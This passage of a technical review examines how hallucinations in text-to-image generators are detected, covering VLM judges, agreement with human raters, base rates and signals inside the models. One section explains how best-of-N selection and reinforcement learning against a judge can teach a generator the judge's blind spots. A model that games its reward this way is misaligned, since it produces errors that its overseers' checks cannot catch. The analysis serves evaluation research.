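| CLIPScore | none | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| TIFA | GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| DSG | GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| DSG | InstructBLIP | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| DSG | Fuyu | 29.5 | 14.2 |

CLIPScore performed nearly as well as GPT-4V on mistakes made by image generators, which matter most for detection, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. The choice of vision-language model made far more difference than the choice between TIFA and DSG.

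This does not make CLIPScore a good detector. T2IScoreScore compares only images for the same prompt, but a detector needs one cut-off that works across prompts, and CLIPScore's values vary with the style of the picture. CLIPScore also led on a second measure, which tests how widely a score separates images with different numbers of errors. That measure ignores whether images with more errors score lower. If there is only one image at each level of error, any difference in score counts as perfect separation, which favours scores such as CLIPScore that almost never produce ties. Saxon and colleagues point out that the rank correlation has the opposite bias, because it penalises a score for distinguishing between images with the same number of errors.

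### How often judges agree with people

Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), is the main recent test of how often model judges agree with human experts. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same prompt, and experts marked the better one. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. Across the benchmark's four tasks, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts 75 to 80 per cent of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 to 75 per cent, and GPT-4o, which many studies still use as a judge, 59 per cent. People reached more than 90 per cent, partly because the benchmark includes only pairs on which the experts largely agreed.

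*Think Before You Score* (2026) reports 70.5 per cent agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the text-to-image pairs alone. *RubricRM* (2026) reports the same 74.4 per cent for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement was lowest on prompts from *WISE*, which depend on world knowledge. On these prompts it ranged from 47 to 66 per cent across judges, according to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

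These figures do not directly measure hallucination detection. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's instructions to the judge, which list creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy. A judge could therefore find every error and still disagree with the experts about which picture is better.

A detector also usually sees one image at a time, which can be harder than comparing two. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.8 per cent of pairs when it saw both images, but on only 36.6 per cent when it rated each image separately. The paper also reports 62.1 per cent for separate ratings, a figure that probably allows for ties. If so, the model often gave both images the same rating.

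VLMs agree with people much more often when the question is simple and has a definite answer. Based on the acceptance rates Bhatnagar reports, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same verdict as people on about 92 per cent of the trained generator's images. Two people agreed on 98 of 100 images in one comparison and on 93 of 100 in another. A good VLM is therefore nearly as reliable as a person at judging images for prompts such as "a photo of three cups", but not at judging overall preference.

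### How the rating form changes the human verdict

Human judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 ratings of images from four generators, using four rating formats. Raters scored the whole image, marked which words of the prompt it showed correctly, answered DSG-style questions about it, or chose the better of two images.

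People agreed most when they were asked about details. On 1,000 prompts from existing datasets, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for single words and from 0.36 to 0.78 for overall scores, depending on the generator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people chose between two images, agreement was below 0.5 in half of the comparisons between generators.

The rating method could also change which generator scored lowest. On the same 1,000 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest average when people answered questions, but the second-highest when they marked words or gave overall scores. Some low scores came from flawed questions. For a prompt that excluded cars, raters were asked whether there were cars, so a correct "no" lowered the score of a good image.

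Even on prompts that people found easy to judge, their ratings of single images predicted their choice between two images only about 70 per cent of the time. A judge that reproduced one kind of human rating perfectly could therefore still do badly against another. Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4 per cent cannot be compared directly with this figure because it comes from different images. For detecting hallucinations, ratings of individual words or requirements are the better standard because they show which part of the prompt people thought the image failed to match.

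### Why better generators make flags less trustworthy

Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of wrong claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from a weaker and a stronger generator.

| | 30% of claims wrong | 5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the judge flags | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct claims that the judge flags | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
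| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 8.7% | 1.2% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but with the stronger generator there are fewer errors to find and more correct claims to flag by mistake. For 77 per cent of its flags to be right with the stronger generator, the judge would have to flag only about 1.2 per cent of correct claims instead of 10 per cent.

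The judge would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because stronger models tend to make subtler ones. If it caught 60 per cent of them, only 24 per cent of its flags would be right.

Flagging a whole image because one claim failed makes false alarms even more common. If the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of satisfied claims and its mistakes are independent, an image that satisfies all four claims in its prompt has a 34 per cent chance of at least one false flag ($1 - 0.9^4$). With ten claims, the chance is 65 per cent.

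More encouragingly, the last row of the table shows that claims the judge accepts become more trustworthy as generators improve, so a fairly weak judge can still be useful for choosing safe examples. Llama 4 had an AUROC of only 67.8 on GPT-4o's captions, but when Saito and colleagues kept the 20 per cent of sentences it scored highest, the share of wrong sentences fell to 5.0 per cent.

### Selecting and training with the judge's score

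Developers use a vision-language model's score to evaluate finished images, and also to choose between images or train the generator. These last two uses change which errors remain.

In best-of-N selection, the generator draws several images for a prompt and a VLM keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose that the prompt is too hard and all 16 images are wrong, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of fooling the VLM. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one image fools it is

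$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

The selected image will then almost always look correct to the VLM, and probably to any other judge with the same weaknesses.

Bhatnagar measured this effect. For each prompt, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B chose the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Bhatnagar compared it with a single image from a version of the same generator trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was the GenEval score, which training had raised from 0.63 to 0.95. The table shows the share of images that people and two automatic judges accepted.

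| Judged by | Best of 16 images | One image from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| VLM (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Object detector with GenEval's rules | 59.5% | 70.4% |

People preferred the trained generator's images to those selected by another VLM by 5.5 points. The VLM judge rated the two about equally because it accepted 34.7 per cent of the wrong images among those selected, compared with 18.8 per cent of the trained generator's wrong images. Two other VLM judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made the same kind of mistake. A judge that does well on ordinary images can therefore do much worse on images that another VLM has selected.

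The difference was about twice as large when measured by the object-detector judge as when measured by people. The judge accepted 89.7 per cent of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9 per cent of the correct images that the VLM had selected. This gap was widest for prompts with colours, which the judge checks with the same CLIP classifier that the reward uses. Using a different colour classifier did not remove the gap, so the shared classifier does not fully explain it.

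Reinforcement learning can teach a generator a judge's blind spots without any intention to deceive. If the reward model accepts four cups as three, an image with four cups earns as much as a correct one, and training has no reason to make it rarer. In the extreme case, the generator learns to produce only images that the judge accepts. With a judge that catches 80 per cent of wrong images and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, a generator that starts with 30 per cent wrong images would end with

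$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.087$$

The share of wrong images would fall from 30 per cent to 8.7 per cent, but the judge would accept every image and could no longer find any of the remaining errors. This assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same image and that training does not change the images in other ways.

Real training may not reach this extreme. The trained generator's wrong images passed the object-detector judge 9.4 per cent of the time, less often than the wrong images selected by the VLM (13.6 per cent). In this case, training seems to have made correct images easier for this kind of judge to recognise, rather than teaching the generator to fool it. But Bhatnagar cites several studies in which the reward rose while image quality fell.

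One response is to train a better judge before using it as a reward. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores differed from human ratings by 0.51 on average, close to GPT-5's 0.52 but worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.40. A more accurate judge misses fewer errors, but training a generator against it still favours the errors it does miss.

### What the remedies gain

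Adding a separate tool helps most when its mistakes differ from the VLM's. Bhatnagar's two judges can be combined in two ways, and the published acceptance rates are enough to calculate the results of both. The table uses the trained generator's images, 24 per cent of which people judged to be wrong. The last column assumes that the judges would be just as accurate on images from a generator that gets only 5 per cent wrong.

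| Rule for flagging an image | Wrong images caught | Correct images flagged | Flags that are right (24% wrong) | Flags that are right (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM rejects it | 81.2% | 5.0% | 84% | 46% |
| Object-detector judge rejects it | 90.6% | 10.3% | 74% | 32% |
| Either judge rejects it | 92.7% | 12.6% | 70% | 28% |
| Both judges reject it | 79.1% | 2.7% | 90% | 61% |

Flagging an image when either judge rejects it catches the most errors. Among images the VLM selected, this cuts the share of wrong images that pass from 34.7 to 11.0 per cent, but it also rejects 22 per cent of the correct ones. For a strong generator, flagging only when both judges reject seems better, because it catches almost as many errors as the VLM alone, with about half the false alarms. However, the 2.7 per cent is only about eight images, so the exact size of this advantage is uncertain.

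**Using several VLMs** brings a smaller gain. Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini. Compared with the better model alone, this raised the AUROC by 4.2 points on GPT-4o's captions and 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's, but lowered it by 0.7 points on Llama 4's own. VLMs also tend to miss their own errors, so at least one judge should come from a different family than the model it is checking. This did not help with the selected images, which VLMs from different families misjudged.

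Better questions can help as much as a better VLM. Wiles and colleagues changed TIFA in three steps. They had the language model write a question for every important word of the prompt, accounted for how confident the VLM was in its answers, and removed questions that did not follow from the prompt. On prompts from existing datasets, the correlation with people's overall scores rose from 0.32 to 0.34, then 0.42, then 0.51, with the same VLM throughout.

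GenEval checks colours by cropping the image to one object, which is only as reliable as the model that examines the crop. The object-detector judge, which follows GenEval's rules, accepted correct images from the two sets at rates that differed by about 21 points on prompts with colours and about 5 points on other prompts. A crop of one object also can't show whether it is to the left of another, because that requires the positions of both.

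Human review is the most reliable remedy and the most expensive. In Bhatnagar's study, a person who looked through up to eight images per prompt found a correct one for 79.1 per cent of the prompts. The two automatic judges chose a correct image from the same eight for only 69.8 per cent. The person saw the images one after another, which may have made their judgements somewhat more lenient.

A judge can reduce human work even when most of its flags are wrong. In the example with 5 per cent wrong claims, a reviewer who checked only the 135 flagged claims out of 1,000 would find 40 of the 50 errors. To estimate how many errors the judge misses, the reviewer would also have to check a random sample of the claims it accepted. Only about 1.2 per cent of the accepted claims are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about one error on average and often none.

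## Whether signals inside the model reveal errors in images as they do in text

The checks on generated images described so far need a finished image and an outside program to examine it, and such programs make mistakes. A warning signal inside the generator would remove the need for an outside program and could come before the image is finished. If a generator takes 50 steps to draw an image and the requested teapot is already missing at step 5, stopping there saves nine-tenths of the computation. VLMs that write about images have such signals, so researchers have looked for similar ones in image generators.

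### Warning signs when a VLM writes text

A VLM divides an image into pieces called tokens and, as it writes each word, gives each token a weight, called attention. In *DHCP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns differ between correct and hallucinated answers, and trained a small network to tell the two kinds of answer apart. For the VLM LLaVA-1.5, the network receives about 590,000 weights per answer.

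The DHCP detector works well on questions like those it was trained on, but less well on others. The researchers wrote 81,612 new POPE-style questions about MSCOCO photographs, and the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 12.5 per cent of them wrongly. DHCP caught 88 per cent of the wrong answers, and 87 per cent of the answers it flagged were wrong. On photographs from another collection, GQA, it caught 65 per cent of the wrong answers, and only 42 per cent of those it flagged were wrong. On captions, the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. With another VLM, InstructBLIP, DHCP's F1 on hallucinated answers was 95 for questions about objects, but 50 for attributes and 56 for relations. It reached 56 on relations by also flagging 77 per cent of the correct answers.

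Part of the success on MSCOCO comes from learning the habits of its annotators. Reversing every answer that DHCP flagged raised Qwen's share of "yes" answers for objects listed as present in POPE from 76.8 to 96.5 per cent. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3 per cent of those objects are not in the photographs, so the correct share is at most 90.7 per cent.

*DHCP* averages attention over a whole caption, so two wrong words among fifty hardly change the result. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* compares its own detector with a version of DHCP that reads the attention for one object word at a time. *OPERA* (2023) uses attention to prevent errors instead of flagging them. It found that VLMs tend to hallucinate when they attend mostly to a few earlier words that summarise the text so far and too little to the image. Its method penalises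 continuations that show this pattern and, if necessary, goes back to choose a different word.

Another warning sign is disagreement between repeated answers. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, ask a VLM the same question five more times, each time with different wording and a more heavily blurred image. A language model groups the answers by meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

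$$U = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The uncertainty is 0 if all five answers agree and 1.6 (with natural logarithms) if all five differ. An answer counts as a hallucination if the uncertainty is above 1. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, the method correctly classified 82.1 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers, compared with 72.5 per cent when the model answered the same question and image repeatedly without changes. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Slightly weaker blurring lowered the figure to 74.3 per cent, and using a larger language model to reword the question lowered it to 73.4 per cent.

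### Why text suits these methods

A VLM writes one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. As Betti (2026), in *Active Evaluation for Generative AI*, sets out, the probability of a whole text $Y$, given an image $I$ and an instruction $X$, is the product

$$p(Y \mid I, X) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid I, X, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Suppose a VLM writes "a bowl with three red apples" and gives "three" a probability of 0.5 and "two" a probability of 0.4. The close probabilities are a warning only about the number of apples, because that word states the number. A low probability doesn't always indicate an error, though, because the probability may be split between words with similar meanings, such as "red" and "crimson". VL-Uncertainty reduces this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

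### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

During training, a diffusion model sees images with different amounts of random noise mixed in. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

$\bar{\alpha}_t$ is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when the image is almost all noise. The model learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and the prompt. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. Many generators do this on a compressed version of the image and use attention to connect the prompt's words with parts of the image.

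At any step, the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ also gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

The early estimates are vague and the later ones are sharp, but none comes with a probability that the image contains three apples. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) points out that diffusion models may not calculate the probability of an image at all. Even when a generator does, that probability is a poor measure of what the image depicts. Swapping the black and white stripes of a zebra changes many pixels, but the image still shows a zebra.

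The probability of a claim $k$ would have to cover every possible image that satisfies it:

$$P(k \mid T) = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ satisfies } k]\; p(x \mid T)\, dx$$

One could estimate this by generating 100 images from the prompt $T$ and counting those with three apples. But a judge would have to count the apples in each image, and a result of 70 per cent would not show which 30 images are wrong.

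### Stopping a faulty image early

A detector can still learn to recognise errors partway through generation. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) presents HEaD+, which detects one kind of error, a missing object that the prompt requested. Which objects appear depends strongly on the random starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. For prompts with four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all four in only 31 per cent of images, but at least one of 11 seeds gave a complete image for 80 per cent of the prompts. If all the prompts were equally hard, the second figure would be about 98 per cent, so a new seed will not help with some of them.

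HEaD+ works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the prompt while the generator is drawing.
2. At a chosen step, the detector takes the estimate of the finished image, the attention map for each object's name, and an embedding of the name.
3. A trained network combines the three and predicts, for each object, whether it will be in the finished image.
4. If any object is likely to be missing, the generator starts again with a new seed.

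The training data consist of nearly 45,000 images from 4,100 prompts. OWLv2, an object detector that can search for any named object, labelled the objects in each finished image. The table shows the results at three of the 50 steps.

| Step | Missing objects caught | Present objects correctly passed | Computing time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 90.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
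| 25 | 77.0% | 93.4% | 14.2% |

Predicting later is more accurate but saves less time. The detector also discards some good images. When the prompt has four objects, it discards about a third of the complete images at step 5.

The time savings come from a simulation whose published code contains two mistakes. The code gives objects present in a faulty image the same chance of triggering a restart as missing objects, which exaggerates the savings. It also counts the time of a full run when the detector wrongly stops a good image, which understates them. The published savings fit prompts with four objects, for which 31 per cent of images contain every object. With both mistakes corrected, stopping at step 5 would save about 23 per cent of the time if each faulty image lacked one object and about 38 per cent if it lacked two.

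HEaD+ also improved the images. When the generator PixArt-α could restart up to five times, the share of its images with at least four of five requested objects rose from 42.8 to 51.7 per cent. But OWLv2 checked these images as well, so some of the gain may reflect what OWLv2 recognises easily. Betti and colleagues did not compare the method with generating several full images and keeping the best.

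Most of the useful information in HEaD+ seems to come from the estimated picture, not from attention. At step 25, HEaD+ caught 77.0 per cent of missing objects with all three inputs, 74.8 per cent without the attention maps and 62.4 per cent without the estimated picture. It is therefore more like an external checker applied to an unfinished image than like DHCP, which uses only attention.

### Images that fall between the training examples

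*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, by Aithal, Maini and colleagues, identifies a cause of errors and uses it to derive a signal for detecting them. In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The model sometimes produced numbers between the clusters, such as 1.5, which had practically no chance of occurring in the data. The paper calls each cluster a "mode" and this error "mode interpolation".

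The error comes from how the model removes noise. Between clusters at 1 and 2, the correct direction changes abruptly at 1.5, because values just below it should move towards 1 and values just above it towards 2. A neural network learns a smoother change, so some samples get stuck between the clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the exact directions, the error disappeared. When the clusters were arranged on a grid, the model blended only nearest neighbours.

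Similar errors occurred in pictures. Each training image could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5 per cent of the generated images repeated a shape. Here the blending took place in the network's internal representation, between images with a square at the top and images with one at the bottom.

Samples caught between modes are unstable. In the experiments with numbers, the estimate of the finished result settled down in the last steps for normal samples but kept changing for hallucinated ones. The detector measures its variance over a range of steps from $T_1$ to $T_2$:

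$$\text{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_2 - T_1|} \sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2} \left( \hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \bar{x}_0 \right)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_0^{(t)}$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $\bar{x}_0$ is the average of the estimates over the range.

| Training data | Hallucinations caught | Normal samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
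| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

Only about 5 per cent of the images of simple shapes are hallucinated, so about half of the detector's flags on them would be wrong.

The hands are the only realistic test, and the sample is small. The model learned from 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background, and the researchers labelled about 130 of the images it generated, 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. With so few, the true detection rate could be from about 65 to 90 per cent. None of the models in the table received a text prompt. The best range of steps also varied with the data, so choosing a range for a large generator would probably require labelled examples.

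### Measuring a generator's uncertainty in words

The closest equivalent of VL-Uncertainty would be to generate several images from one prompt and measure how much they differ. Franchi and colleagues tried this with two images per prompt. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts based on satellite images, microscope images and textures, which the generators had presumably seen less often in training. A good measure of uncertainty should be higher for the unusual prompts. Comparing the two images pixel by pixel gave an average AUROC of 39 on the satellite prompts and 47 on the microscope prompts, both worse than guessing. Two good images of the same thing can differ in colour, texture and layout, so a difference between images doesn't suggest an error in the way a difference between answers does.

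Their own method, PUNC (Prompt-based UNCertainty), moves the comparison into words. A VLM describes the generated image, and a program compares the description with the prompt. If $T$ is what the prompt mentions and $V$ what the image shows, PUNC approximates two quantities:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap V|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap V|}{|V|}$$

Low recall is meant to indicate that the generator lacks knowledge of something in the prompt, and low precision that the prompt is vague and the generator has filled in the missing details. Recall could also serve as a rough measure of unmet requirements, and precision as a rough measure of added content.

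Recall based on matching word sequences gave an average AUROC of 89 on the satellite prompts and 91 on the microscope prompts, but only 57 on textures. For vague prompts, such as "An image of" followed by a single thing, precision gave an AUROC of almost exactly 100. This result is nearly guaranteed, because if a prompt has six words and the description has sixty, at most a tenth of the description can match, however good the image is. The ordinary prompts were detailed, so precision may only be measuring prompt length.

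These tests show whether PUNC can recognise unusual or vague prompts, not wrong images. PUNC also depends on an outside VLM's description of the finished image, so it is not a signal from inside the generator.

### Generators that do produce probabilities

Some generators work more like language models. Infinity, which Qiao and colleagues examined with *InfiHall-Bench*, builds an image from tokens, first on a coarse grid and then on finer ones. It predicts each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens, so every token has a probability.

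One of the benchmark's 411 prompts asks for a man on a sidewalk carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle with a basket on the front. By the fifth scale, a grid of 12 by 12, Infinity-2B had drawn the man, the bicycle and the basket, but the man seemed to be pushing or riding the bicycle and held no recognisable chair. The finer scales sharpened the scene without correcting it. Qiao and colleagues observed the same pattern in other images, although the scale at which the error became fixed varied. If errors rarely disappear later, there would be little benefit in delaying a check, but no single scale would be right for every image.

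The largest version, Infinity-8B, scored 96 out of 100 for drawing the right overall scene but 57 for spatial relations. A spatial relation involves many tokens at several scales, so no single probability corresponds to the claim that the man is behind the bicycle.

Qiao and colleagues used token probabilities for training, not detection. Each token consists of $D$ bits, and they defined its confidence as the average probability that the model gives to the correct bits of a training image:

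$$c_t = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} P(y_{t,j} \mid y_{<t}, \text{prompt})$$

Tokens with a confidence below 0.3 count fully in training, and those above 0.7 do not count. This weighting raised the overall score by 0.8 to 1.1 points compared with training on all tokens equally. The paper states that low confidence does not exactly identify hallucinated tokens and uses it only as a low-compute indication of where the model is still uncertain. It gives no detection rate, and the rate cannot be inferred from the small gain in score.

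### Errors that leave no signal

A model can be confident when it is wrong. VL-Uncertainty misses the error when a VLM gives the same wrong answer to all five versions of a question. Asking the VLM to rate its confidence doesn't help much, because Zhang, Zhang and Zheng found that it usually rates its wrong answers as certain. An image generator that almost always draws round cookies might also show no sign of uncertainty when a prompt asks for a square one.

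Signals based on uncertainty have particular trouble with factual errors. If most training pictures of Roman cavalry wrongly show stirrups, a new picture with stirrups lies well within the training data, and the model's estimates of the finished image should settle normally. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination by comparison with the training data, so such a picture would not count as one. HEaD+ would also miss the stirrups, because it checks only for objects named in the prompt. For the same reason, it misses an orange added to a bowl of apples.

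Many users have no access to these signals, because a company that offers a generator online usually returns only the finished image, without attention maps or intermediate estimates. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, five of the 18 detectors for image-to-text tasks use a model's internal signals, but none of the nine for generated images do. The company could run a detector such as HEaD+ and return a warning with the image. Users without access to the signals can only request several images for the same prompt and compare them, which costs more and again requires a judge to decide which differences matter.
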